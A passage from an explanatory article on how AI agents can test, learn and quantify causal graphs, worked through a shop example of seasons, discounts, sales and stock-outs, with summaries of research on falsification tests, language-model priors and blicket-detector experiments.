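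The failed test shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify what. Within each season, stock-outs are about equally common with and without a discount, so an arrow from discount to stock-outs seems unnecessary. An arrow from season to stock-outs would fit, perhaps because the supplier restocks more slowly in the busy season. But the graph's arrows might be right and its measure of sales too coarse, if "high" covers both 60 items in the slow season and 90 in the busy one.

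A hidden common cause could also explain the counts. Fresh deliveries might both raise sales and prevent stock-outs. If slow-season sales were rarely high without a delivery, most slow-season days in the table would have full shelves. Sales are a collider on the path S → Y ← delivery → W, so looking only at high-sales days opens that path. To tell these explanations apart, the owner would have to start recording deliveries and the number of items sold.

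*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works through such repairs systematically. It can add or remove an arrow or a hidden variable, change the form of a mechanism, or change its numbers. It prefers to change numbers and mechanisms first, and it rejects any repair that contradicts earlier evidence. That check is useful here because it would reject a repair that changed only the numbers.

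### Graphs that pass too easily

Suppose the owner adds the arrow from season to stock-outs and, after another failed test, the arrow from discount to stock-outs. Each repair is reasonable, but the graph now has an arrow between every pair of its four variables. It implies no independences, so no pattern of independence in the records can contradict it.

The graph still rules out some results of interventions. No arrows lead from stock-outs to sales, so taking goods off the shelves before opening should not reduce sales that day. Most shopkeepers would expect that prediction to fail. If it did, the graph would probably need separate variables for the morning and the afternoon.

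Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, warn that AI agents make it easy to keep revising an analysis until it looks convincing. Revising a graph is fine in itself, and *DMCD* (2026), a method that checks a drafted graph against data, uses mismatches to refine it. But the owner cannot independently test a new arrow with the same counts that suggested it, and needs counts from new days.

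Markov-equivalent graphs imply the same independences, so they pass and fail the same tests on records. The original shop graph has seven Markov-equivalent alternatives, including the one produced by reversing the arrow between season and discount.

Almost any graph will pass a test on weak data. With 50 days of records instead of 1,000, a real difference between 66% and 46% would be statistically significant only about one time in six. Passing a test therefore supports a graph only if the test had a good chance of detecting an error in it.

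### Comparing a graph with shuffled copies

Real data violate some of the independences implied by almost any causal graph, partly because statistical tests of independence raise false alarms at a rate that nobody knows in advance, so it is hard to say how many violations are too many. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) compares the graph with copies that have the same shape but randomly shuffled variable names. Each copy implies the same number of independences, but between different variables. The graph passes if at most 5% of the copies have as few violations as it does.

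They tried this on three datasets for which experts had a generally accepted graph or a good working guess:

| Data | Variables | Arrows | Claims violated | Shuffled copies that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in 853 human cells | 11 | 19 | 8% | 3.1% |
| 398 car models | 6 | 9 | 50% | about 0% |
| Services in a cloud application | 39 | 40 | 22% | about 0% |

The car graph got half its claims wrong but still did better than nearly all its shuffled copies. If graphs were rejected whenever more than 5% of their claims failed, the false-alarm rate the tests nominally allow, all three would have been rejected. The comparison with shuffled copies is still demanding. Eulig and colleagues simulated experts who knew every arrow among 80% of the variables and guessed the rest, and on average their graphs failed this comparison on all three datasets.

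The method also checks whether the graph is specific enough to test. If more than 5% of the shuffled copies are Markov-equivalent to the original, Eulig and colleagues do not count the graph as falsifiable by this method. The four names in the shop's graph can be arranged in 24 ways, and two of these, the original and the one that swaps season and discount, imply the same independences. That is 8.3%, so the shop's graph would fail this check no matter how many days of records the shop had.

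A graph that beats its shuffled copies can still be wrong. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) tests the stricter hypothesis that a graph is the true one. The test needs only one abnormal event besides ordinary records, and it relies on the principle that a mild disturbance rarely causes an extreme one. If a graph can explain an extreme value only by a nearly normal cause, the graph is probably wrong.

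One version of the test leaves out the variable where the event began and finds the most surprising value among the other L variables, given their supposed direct causes. If a value that extreme has probability q, the p-value is

p = 1 − (1 − q)ᴸ

With q = 1 in 10,000 and L = 20, p is about 0.002, and the test rejects the graph.

For another cloud application, the causal graph was the engineers' map of which services depend on which, with the arrows reversed. It did better than its shuffled copies in every scenario, but the outlier tests rejected it for almost all the anomalies under heavy traffic. For this application, Orchard and colleagues used a version of the tests that assumes at most one path links any two variables, so some rejections may reflect that assumption rather than a wrong arrow. On measurements from a laboratory device with a well-understood graph, the tests rejected the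 graph no more often than their false-alarm rate allows.

### Checking a learning algorithm against itself

Eulig and colleagues designed their test mainly for graphs that people draw. An algorithm that learns a graph from records often uses the independences in them, so those independences can't also serve as evidence for the graph. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) instead runs the algorithm again on subsets of the variables and checks whether the resulting graphs could all belong to one larger graph. For example, an algorithm might infer that discounts affect sales when given season, discount and sales, but that sales affect discounts when given discount, sales and stock-outs. Even without knowing the true graph, the owner can tell that at least one of these results is wrong.

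Faller and colleagues generated 100 datasets that met all of one algorithm's assumptions, and still found many contradictions in its output, presumably because the samples were finite. The more contradictions there were, the more errors the algorithm's full graph tended to have, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for how densely connected the true graph was. When they used the contradictions to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they picked the better or an equally good one for 72% of the datasets. Choosing at random would have done so for about 52%, so the contradictions are a helpful but unreliable guide.

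Consistency is also easy to achieve with uninformative graphs. Faller and colleagues describe an algorithm that ranks the variables by a simple rule, draws an arrow between every pair, and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs never contradict each other because they do not determine the size of any effect. When an algorithm's graphs do contradict each other, that is evidence that the algorithm is unreliable on those data, but not evidence against a particular graph, because the algorithm may have found the true graph from the full set of variables and made its mistake on a subset.

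### Predictions about the agent's own actions

An agent can test its graph more severely by predicting what its own actions will do. For example, an agent that ignores the season might predict, from the manager's totals, that offering a discount will raise the chance of high sales from 30% to 70%. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* proves that when a hidden factor influences both actions and outcomes, even the best predictor learned from observation can keep a fixed error in predicting the effects of interventions.

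If the agent sets discounts by coin toss, it should expect high sales on 70 of 100 discount days, but it will see about 55. If its model were right, a result that low would occur about once in a thousand tries.

An agent can learn faster by choosing actions for which rival causal models predict different results. Suppose an agent is testing how discounts affect a shop's sales. In the busy season, its model gives a 70% chance of high sales on a day with a discount and the shop's true graph gives 80%, so a few days of data do little to distinguish them. In the slow season, the agent's model still gives 70%, but the true graph gives 30%. If the agent imposes a discount on ten slow-season days and sales are high on three of them, that result is about 30 times as likely under the true graph as under the agent's model.

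Zhao and colleagues' agent chooses its experiments on this principle. It keeps several structural causal models and runs the intervention for which their predictions differ most. On a benchmark of invented physical worlds, its explanations scored 75.1%, compared with 47.5% when it chose experiments at random. These experiments were simulated, which makes them cheaper than experiments in a shop.

An agent's own actions are not always valid experiments. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) assumes that actions depend only on recorded information and on chance unrelated to the system. A shop agent would violate this assumption if it offered discounts whenever it saw a queue outside but never recorded the queue.

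A successful action is a weak test of an agent's causal graph. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) finds that AI agents can fix systems they cannot explain, even when their own experiments have produced the evidence that would identify the cause.

### What an agent should record

Language-model agents do not reliably notice refutations on their own. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs and found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of their reasoning traces and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. In the 1,200 rule-guessing games of *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), preferring tests that fit the current guess strongly predicted failure. Newer models may do better, but a written record lets someone else check for refutations the agent missed.

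The record should include predictions made before the test. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) fixes in advance which outcomes will support a rule and which will count against it. A test is inconclusive if the required conditions never arose or the result was ambiguous. The event that first suggested a rule cannot validate it by itself, and neither can a success that came from using the rule. That last restriction would stop a shop agent from treating each profitable busy-season discount as more proof that discounts work.

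Each arrow also needs its own evidence, including evidence against it. *CSQL* (2026), which builds causal databases from documents, stores the number of documents that support each arrow and links to them. This makes a claim easy to trace, but documents that repeat a claim have not necessarily tested it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) goes further by storing the tests designed to break each rule and whether the rule later failed.

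Whether the agent rejects a false arrow also depends on how it combines evidence from repeated trials. The formal rule in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* keeps an arrow if the expected response follows the action in at least one trial. The agent is therefore unlikely to miss a real arrow, but it accumulates false ones. If the expected response occurs by coincidence in 5% of trials, the agent has a 92% chance of keeping a false arrow after 50 trials.

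The agent should also record rejected alternatives, or it may propose them again later. After two contradicted predictions, the method in *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) moves an explanation to a list of ruled-out explanations, with the reasons. Two failures would be too few in the shop, where even a correct explanation's prediction of high sales on a busy-season discount day fails one time in five, so the agent has to test predicted frequencies over many days.

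The more tests an agent runs, the more likely a correct graph is to fail at least one. If an agent ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and rejected its graph after any failure, it would reject a correct graph 64% of the time. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) addresses a related problem, accepting a false hypothesis after many tests, by combining the test results to control the overall error rate.

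After the owner adds the arrow from season to stock-outs, the record for the arrow still missing, from discount to stock-outs, might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With season and sales known, discounts do not affect stock-outs |
| Next test | Set discounts by coin toss on 200 busy-season days |
| Prediction | Stock-outs on 70% of high-sales days, with or without a discount |
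| Counts against the claim | A gap of more than 15 percentage points |
| Earlier evidence | The manager's records, which suggested the current graph and so do not test it |
| Rejected alternative | No arrow from season to stock-outs; the seasonal gap in the same records contradicts it |
| Still open | A finer measure of sales; unrecorded deliveries |

If the claim is true, a gap of more than 15 points should appear about one time in twenty. The test would include about 100 discounts, each losing the shop 10 on average, so it would cost about 1,000. The owner may reasonably decide the answer is not worth that much and mark the missing arrow as untested.

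## Learning which arrows exist

An agent in an unfamiliar business may have no causal graph to test, and many are possible. Four variables allow 543 acyclic graphs (graphs in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start), and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. Structure learning narrows these down using records, experiments or what people have written about the subject.

### Independence tests

The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables are independent, either outright or with some other variables held fixed. Given enough data from the shop example, it deletes two of the six links, the one between discount and stock-outs and the one between season and stock-outs, because both pairs are independent when sales are held fixed. The other four links are correct, but they don't yet have directions.

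The algorithm gets directions from colliders, which are variables that two arrows point into. If two unlinked variables share a neighbour and are independent until someone holds that neighbour fixed, the neighbour is a collider. Discount and stock-outs share the neighbour sales, but they are related until sales are held fixed, so sales is not a collider between them. The same is true of season and stock-outs. The algorithm therefore stops with four links and no arrows.

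No other method could narrow down the graphs further from these records. Eight of the 543 graphs have these four links and no collider between unlinked variables. These eight, the shop's own graph and seven others, are Markov equivalent, so they fit any observational data from the shop equally well. In one of them, stock-outs cause high sales, high sales cause the busy season, and sales and season together cause discounts.

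Even this limited result depends on assumptions that Kori and Russo also make for their causal world models. One is that there are no hidden common causes. If nobody recorded the season, the PC algorithm would link discounts directly to sales and attribute the whole 40-point gap to that link. A variant called FCI allows for hidden common causes, but it leaves more links unresolved.

The other assumption, called faithfulness, rules out exact cancellation. Suppose the manager had offered discounts on 40% of busy-season days and 60% of slow-season days. The chance of high sales would then be

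- on discount days: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50
- on other days: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

If the discount lifts sales by exactly as much as the slow season lowers them, the algorithm would delete the link between discounts and sales. It would then treat the season as a collider, with arrows from discounts and sales pointing into it. An exact match is unlikely to arise by accident, but a manager who used discounts to keep sales steady would be working towards a similar one.

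### Scoring whole graphs

Another approach gives each graph a score for how well it fits the records, minus a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which in one version is

score = ln L − (k / 2) × ln n

L is the probability of the records under the graph with its best-fitting numbers, k is how many numbers the graph needs, and n is the number of days. The shop's graph needs nine: one for the season, two for discounts, four for sales and two for stock-outs. An unnecessary arrow from discounts to stock-outs would add two more, which would lower the score by 6.9 points with 1,000 days of records and bring no benefit. The eight equivalent graphs all get the same score, so scoring cannot distinguish them either. Scoring relies on the same assumption about hidden common causes, and an exact cancellation can also lead it to the wrong graph.

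The penalty can also remove a real arrow. In the manager's 1,000 days of data, dropping the arrow from discounts to sales lowers the fit by 4.4 points but lowers the penalty by 6.9. The best-scoring graph therefore shows discounts having no effect, and it would take about 1,700 such days for the score to favor keeping the arrow. The PC algorithm with the usual 5% threshold also wrongly drops the arrow, because discounts and sales are not significantly related once season and stock-outs are both held fixed (p = 0.14).

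With ten variables there are too many graphs to score one by one. Programs usually add and remove arrows step by step as long as the score improves, and may stop before they reach the best graph.

Some methods infer the arrows' directions from records by assuming more about the mechanisms. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) compares several. One family, LiNGAM, assumes that effects are linear and that the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. Fitting such a model in the wrong direction leaves a detectable pattern in the noise. LiNGAM doesn't suit the shop's yes-or-no variables.

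### One experiment on the discount

Suppose the agent sets discounts by coin toss for long enough to detect a ten-point effect, and there are no hidden common causes. The busy season is equally common with and without a discount, so discounts do not affect the season. The two are linked in the manager's records, so an arrow must run from season to discount. Sales change with the discount, so an arrow also runs from discount to sales.

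The other two directions follow, so one experiment has oriented all four arrows. If sales affected the season, the coin toss would have changed the season by way of sales. If stock-outs affected sales, sales would be a collider between discounts and stock-outs, and those two would be independent in the manager's records, but they are not.

The agent can compare possible experiments before paying for any, because it needs only the list of eight graphs.

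| Variable set at random | What responds in the shop | Graphs left | Most that could be left if another of the eight were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Sales, stock-outs | 1 | 3 |
| Season | Discount, sales, stock-outs | 2 | 3 |
| Sales | Stock-outs | 2 | 2 |
| Stock-outs | Nothing | 6 | 6 |

A cautious agent that did not know the true graph might prefer to experiment on sales, because doing so leaves at most two possible graphs. But it cannot set sales directly, and nobody can set the season.

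*CauProphet* includes a tool for this kind of comparison. It lists the combinations of arrows that satisfy a set of rules, checks them against statistical tests and suggests observations that would distinguish between them. The rules can include the order of events. In the shop, the season comes before the day's discount, the discount before the sales, and the sales before the empty shelves. This order leaves only one of the eight graphs. But unlike the coin toss, it doesn't protect against a hidden common cause of discounts and sales.

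Real agents rarely get such a clean experiment. Emailing customers about a discount also reminds them that the shop exists, so the agent changes two things at once. Customers who saw a discount on Monday may wait for another on Tuesday, so one day's coin toss can affect the next day's sales.

Hidden common causes can leave some arrows uncertain even after a well-run experiment. Suppose S recorded the number of people walking past instead of the season. A street festival could bring more people past and make them more willing to spend. The coin toss would still show that discounts raise sales, but not whether foot traffic does.

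### Asking a language model

A language model can often identify the direction of an arrow from the variables' names alone. It can easily identify that the season affects discounts and not the reverse, which the manager could not establish from any number of records. Kıcıman and colleagues were early optimists about this approach in 2023, and Srivastava and colleagues trace to them a method that queries a model about every pair of variables. Many studies then tested such methods on well-known graphs. Their results encouraged the view that a language model can beat statistical methods without using the data.

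Zečević, Willig and colleagues objected in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models only repeat causal facts that people have written down. A model can learn from an encyclopaedia that altitude affects temperature without seeing a measurement. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because the text already contains the causal assumptions that measurements lack. But text also contains false claims, which the model may learn just as readily.

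"Causal Parrots" conjectures that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training text. The paper concedes that proving this would require tracing facts back through the training data, which is hardly feasible. Some of its supporting tests are also out of date. GPT-3 answered questions about chains of up to five causes but failed at six, while GPT-4 answered all the chain questions correctly, though it may have seen them in training.

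It is fine for a tool that proposes arrows to repeat true facts, and Srivastava and colleagues note that even pure recall could save scientists work. But recall can mislead about facts specific to one place. Many shops use discounts to clear stock in slow periods. A model trained on text about such shops would correctly draw an arrow from season to discount, but might place most of this manager's discounts in the slow season even if they happened at other times.

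### Unfamiliar graphs and renamed variables

The well-known graphs were poor tests. Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4 could list every variable in three of six standard graphs from the dataset's name alone. They therefore collected four graphs that experts had published more recently, and evaluated language models whose training data predated them. GPT-4 could list none of the variables in these four. The table gives each method's F1 score on the newer graphs, which is 1 if the method finds every arrow and adds no false ones. On Asia, a standard graph with eight variables, the same language-model method had scored 0.93.

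| Expert graph | Variables | PC algorithm | Language model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 11 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The combined method runs the PC algorithm but does not let it delete or reverse any arrow the language model proposed. It did best on every graph, although it keeps the language model's mistakes. Newer models would probably score higher. The "true" graphs are partly matters of opinion. The Alzheimer's graph contains the arrows that at least two of five experts drew, and the five disagreed considerably.

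Renaming the variables is another way to test for recall. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) replaced the names with those of animals, colours or atoms. The F1 score of its method, MosaCD, fell from 0.93 to 0.67 on Asia and from 0.72 to 0.36 on a graph about liver disease. A competing method's score fell from 0.86 to 0.46 and from 0.92 to 0.25 on the same two graphs. MosaCD also uses data, and without useful names it did roughly as well as versions of the PC algorithm.

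These drops do not prove that the models had memorised the graphs, because a name like "smoking" is evidence about what a variable does, and anyone would draw a worse graph without it. *DMCD* tested for memorisation more directly by asking its language model to complete distinctive sentences from the papers behind its test graphs, and to identify each paper from its list of variables. It found no evidence that recall explained its results.

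*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tested models on answering causal questions rather than drawing graphs. Some of the questions supply the causal structure and the probabilities, so a model doesn't need the variables' names to answer them. Replacing the names with X₁ and X₂ still lowered five small models' accuracy on questions about interventions from 61.8% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The drop was largest on familiar topics, such as vaccines. Accuracy on questions about observed frequencies hardly changed.

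Nine larger models lost 29.6 points on another set of questions, but that result is harder to interpret. Those questions rely on everyday knowledge, and Yu and Zhou replaced all the nouns, which removed some of the information needed to answer. They also made the larger models answer without writing out any reasoning. The results suggest that a model's immediate answers depend heavily on names, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that can reason at length or run a program.

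### When sources disagree

An agent that reads widely will find conflicting causal claims. *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (2026) describes a large graph that stores claims and counterclaims as candidate arrows, with links to their sources, without deciding which are correct. The claims come from study titles, which may not match what the studies found.

CauProphet turns the claims for and against an arrow into a probability:

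p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ), where L = h + weights of supporting claims − weights of contradicting claims

Here h is the agent's starting view. If h is 0 and every claim has weight 1, three claims for an arrow and one against give L = 2 and a probability of 0.88. The formula assumes the claims are independent. If the three supporting claims all came from one press release, they should count as one, and the probability would be 0.5.

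Texts can also conflict with data. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) builds one graph by questioning a language model repeatedly and another from data, and keeps the arrows they share. It decides on each disputed arrow with a score that combines how well the arrow fits the data and how far to trust the language model's judgement. This seems better than always trusting one side, but it cannot settle a direction that the data leave open, so the choice then depends on the language model's output.

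A local fact may contradict what a language model learned in training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt replaces one familiar causal link and the question depends on the replacement. For example, a tester could tell the shop's agent that high sales never empty its shelves, because the supplier restocks every hour, and then ask whether a discount risks a stock-out. An agent that still warned of one would be relying on what is true of most shops.

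### Agents that run their own tests

Psychologists study how children learn causes with a "blicket detector", a machine that turns on when the right objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Blickets can't be identified by their appearance. Under an OR rule, any one blicket turns the machine on, while under an AND rule, all the blickets must be on it together. Researchers now give language-model agents a text version in which the agent chooses which objects to test.

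*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin et al., 2025) found that agents reliably discovered OR rules, where any one cause is enough, but struggled with AND rules, where all the causes are needed, even when the evidence for AND rules was at least as strong. This bias appeared across model families, sizes and prompting methods. Adults have a similar bias, while young children accept AND rules more easily.

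The bias also affects which tests an agent runs. Suppose an agent knows that exactly two of four objects are blickets. Six possible pairs and two possible rules give 12 hypotheses. Testing one object leaves three hypotheses if the machine turns on and nine if it doesn't. Testing two objects together leaves six either way. If the rule is AND, an agent that tests objects one at a time needs three tests to get down to six hypotheses, while testing a pair takes only one.

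GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by making the agent write down many different hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, agents did as well on AND rules as on OR rules, even with eight objects. An explicit list of rival graphs could similarly help a shop agent consider explanations it would not otherwise test.

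*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and 306 adults. Two of the four objects were blickets. The table gives the share of runs that identified both the rule and the blickets correctly.

| Who ran the tests | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
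| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Every model did worse on AND rules, but the gap had nearly closed for GPT-5, which is no longer among the strongest models.

Samiei and colleagues also had some adults propose tests but then see the results of another person's tests. Under the AND rule, 12% of these adults identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched someone else and 69% of those who ran their own tests. A shop agent could be in a similar position if a manager overruled its discounts and the log recorded what the agent had proposed instead of what the shop did.

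In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (April 2026), Alderete, Benthall and colleagues at the company Amigo AI found that agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard AND and OR problem, in which the rule stays fixed. They then changed the rule without warning after the agent had turned the machine on a few times. In the hardest version, the new rule required three particular objects out of five.

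They compared the plain model with two assisted versions. One followed a "context graph", which is a four-stage plan and not a causal graph. The stages were to test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence and verify. The other version also had monitors that checked for problems, such as a rule that had stopped working, and added new stages to the plan.

| Agent | Correct, if it saw evidence after the change | Answered before seeing any such evidence | Correct in all 50 runs |
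|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 22 of 30 | 7 | 70% |
| With the plan | 31 of 33 | 14 | 68% |
| With the plan and monitors | 41 of 43 | 3 | 90% |

The third column counts only runs in which the rule had already changed. The plan helped agents work out the new rule, but it also led more of them to trigger the change and then answer too soon. The monitors mostly prevented that. This is good evidence that an agent benefits from a prompt to doubt its current model, although the designers knew what kind of change was coming and wrote a monitor for it. They also chose the second column's measure only after seeing earlier results.

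Blicket machines are much easier to study than shops. The agent knows all the variables, can set each one directly and sees the result immediately, and there are no hidden common causes. When the machine always follows its rule, one response can be enough to accept an arrow.

Alderete and colleagues also tried a machine that turned on only 70% of the time when the right objects were present. The three agents got 73% to 77% of these problems right, and neither the plan nor the monitors helped. A monitor detected the randomness in 77% of the runs, but the agents could not reliably tell a blicket that had failed to turn on the machine from an object that never would. The shop example is harder still, because slow-season sales are high on 30% of days with a discount and on 20% of days without one.

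## Learning edge strengths

Given the shop's profits and costs, a discount is worth offering only if it raises the chance of high sales by more than 20 percentage points. A correct arrow from discount to sales shows only that a discount affects sales, so the owner also needs an edge strength, a number for how much a change in a cause changes its effect. Researchers measure edge strength in several ways, and the measures can give quite different numbers for the same arrow.

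### Measures of strength

The average effect is the change in the probability of an outcome when somebody imposes the cause instead of withholding it. For the discount it is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

A path coefficient is the change in a variable for each one-unit change in one of its direct causes, when its other direct causes stay the same. Path coefficients are used in linear models, where the effects of the causes add together. The shop's sales mechanism is linear. The probability of high sales is 0.2 + 0.1 × D + 0.5 × S, so the coefficients are 0.1 for the discount (D) and 0.5 for the season (S).

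Path coefficients are easy to combine. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* uses the standard rule of multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the products. The season affects stock-outs through sales (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) and through discounts and then sales (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03), so its total effect is 0.28.

The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a different measure in 1997. Causal power is the probability that a cause produces the effect when no other cause does. For a cause that makes its effect more likely, and with no confounding, the formula is

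power = (P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)) / (1 − P(effect | no cause))

*Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) explains the division with two experiments on mice. In the first, 30 of 60 untreated mice express a gene, and 36 of 60 do after being injected with a chemical. In the second, with a different chemical and gene, the figures are 54 of 60 and all 60. The proportion rises by 0.10 in both experiments. But the first chemical seems to have changed only 6 of the 30 mice it could have changed, while the second changed all 6. Causal power is therefore 0.2 in the first experiment and 1 in the second.

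For the discount arrow, the two measures give these values:

| Measure | Busy season | Slow season | Both seasons together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Causal power | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Out of 100 busy-season days, 70 would have high sales without a discount, and a discount would turn 10 of the other 30 into high-sales days. In the slow season, it would do the same for 10 of the 80 days that would not otherwise have high sales. This reading assumes that a discount never deters buyers.

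Causal power is also the weight of an arrow in a noisy-OR model, where each cause gets its own independent chance to produce the effect. If background causes succeed with probability w₀ and the discount with probability w₁, the probability of high sales on a discount day is

1 − (1 − w₀) × (1 − w₁)

Griffiths and Tenenbaum show that the simple difference is the best estimate of strength if the causes' effects are additive, and causal power is the best estimate if the causes combine by noisy-OR. Choosing a measure therefore means assuming how the causes combine.

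The wrong choice can cost the shop money. Suppose an agent learns the weight of 0.33 in the busy season and applies it in the slow season. It will predict high sales on 1 − 0.8 × 0.67, or about 47%, of discount days, when the true figure is 30%. That is a predicted gain of 27 points over a day without a discount, so the agent will offer a discount that loses money. An agent that stored the plain difference would have predicted the correct 30%. In the mouse experiments, though, noisy-OR looks like the more natural assumption.

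### Whether an arrow exists and how strong it is

A weak effect can be very well established, and a strong one can rest on a handful of cases. Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite an estimate that smoking raises the probability of lung cancer by only about 0.00083 on the simple difference, yet nobody doubts that arrow. They define a separate quantity, causal support, for the evidence that an arrow exists:

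support = log( P(data | arrow) / P(data | no arrow) )

Each probability is an average over all possible strengths of the arrow and the background causes, so it doesn't depend on a single estimate of those strengths.

Suppose the agent sets discounts by coin toss and sees high sales on 22 of 40 discount days and 18 of 40 other days. The estimated effect of a discount on the probability of high sales is 0.10. But if every rate of high sales was equally likely beforehand, these results are about 2.5 times as likely without an arrow from discounts to sales as with one. If the agent instead sees high sales on 220 of 400 discount days and 180 of 400 other days, the estimated effect is still 0.10, but the results are almost five times as likely with the arrow as without it.

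Finding no difference is also better evidence against an arrow when sales are low than when they are high. If sales are high on all eight discount days and all eight other days, the discount had no room to raise them, so the data provide almost no evidence about the arrow. If sales are low on all sixteen days, the discount failed to raise them eight times, which is fairly good evidence against an arrow.

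When people judge a cause, they seem to mix how strong it is with how sure they are that it has an effect at all. In one experiment that Griffiths and Tenenbaum reanalysed, participants' ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with causal support, 0.89 with the simple difference and 0.88 with causal power. Lu (2008) found that people's judgements about whether a causal link exists depend less on sample size, and more on causal power and how common the effect is, than a Bayesian model without built-in expectations about causes predicts. A manager who calls the effect of discounts "strong" may therefore mean partly that it is large and partly that it is certain. An agent that records the answer as a single number can't separate size from certainty afterwards.

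### When nobody recorded the season

With data on the season, the agent can correct the misleading 0.40 gap in the manager's records. Without that data, the records show only that sales were high on 350 of the 500 days with a discount and 150 of the 500 days without one. To find the effect of a daily discount, the owner would have to know how many of the 500 days without a discount would have had high sales with one. That number could be anywhere from 0 to 500, so a discount every day would have produced between 350 and 850 days of high sales in 1,000. Never offering a discount would likewise have produced between 150 and 650.

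The lowest possible effect is therefore (350 − 650) / 1,000 = −0.30, and the highest is (850 − 150) / 1,000 = 0.70. With a yes-or-no cause and outcome, this range is always one unit wide, however many days the records cover. It also always includes zero, so without further assumptions, such records can't show whether discounts help or hurt.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If discounts never lower sales, the effect is at least 0. If the manager tended to pick days that would have sold well anyway, it is at most 0.40. Both assumptions are believable in a shop, and together they put the effect between 0 and 0.40. But the owner's decision depends on whether the effect exceeds 0.20, and this range includes values on both sides of that threshold.

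An error in one strength also carries over to later predictions. An agent that uses 0.40 for the discount will predict that a discount raises the risk of stock-outs by 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, when the true figure is 0.05. The error shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15 because the coefficient on the arrow from sales to stock-outs, 0.5, is below 1. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* points out that such errors can also grow along a path, or cancel where several paths meet.

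### How long a test takes

A coin toss removes the confounding, but chance variation remains. To have an 80% probability of detecting the true effect of 0.10 with a test at the 5% level, the agent needs this many days in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.10² ≈ 390

That makes about 780 days, more than two years. An effect half as large would take about four times as long. If the agent compares only days from the same season, it needs about 290 days per group, because the season no longer adds to the variation. A calendar therefore shortens the test, even though randomisation already prevents bias from the season.

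Each discount loses the shop 10 on average, so the 780-day test would cost about 3,900. Whether that is expensive depends on what the agent would do without the test. If it took the 0.40 as correct and offered a discount every day, the shop would lose 7,800 over the same period.

With 390 days per group, the estimate would usually have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A typical range would be 3 to 17 points, which excludes both 0 and the 20 points a discount needs to pay for itself. With 100 days per group, the margin would be about 14 points. An estimate would then have to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant, so a test this small can detect the arrow only when it overestimates the arrow's strength. If an agent ran many small tests and recorded only the significant effects, the strengths in its graph would be too high.

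### Interactions, feedback and delays

The shop's discount adds ten points in either season, so one number describes it. Suppose a discount at another shop adds 30 points in the slow season but subtracts 10 in the busy season, when regular customers dislike the crowds. If the seasons are equally long, the average effect is again ten points, and an agent that knows only the average will never offer a discount. The best policy is to offer one throughout the slow season, which gains 10 a day.

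To measure such an interaction, the agent has to estimate the effect separately in each season, using half the days for each, and then compare the two estimates. Detecting a ten-point difference between the two effects therefore takes about four times as many days as detecting a ten-point average effect. Whether causes interact also depends on how strength is measured. In the original shop, season and discount do not interact if strength is a difference in probability, but they do if it is causal power, which is 0.33 in one season and 0.13 in the other.

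When there is feedback, an edge's strength depends on how long the agent keeps acting. Suppose a day of high sales raises the chance of high sales the next day by 0.20 because customers talk. A discount then adds 0.10 today, 0.02 tomorrow, 0.004 the day after and so on, for a total of 0.125. To represent this without a loop, the graph needs a separate sales variable for each day.

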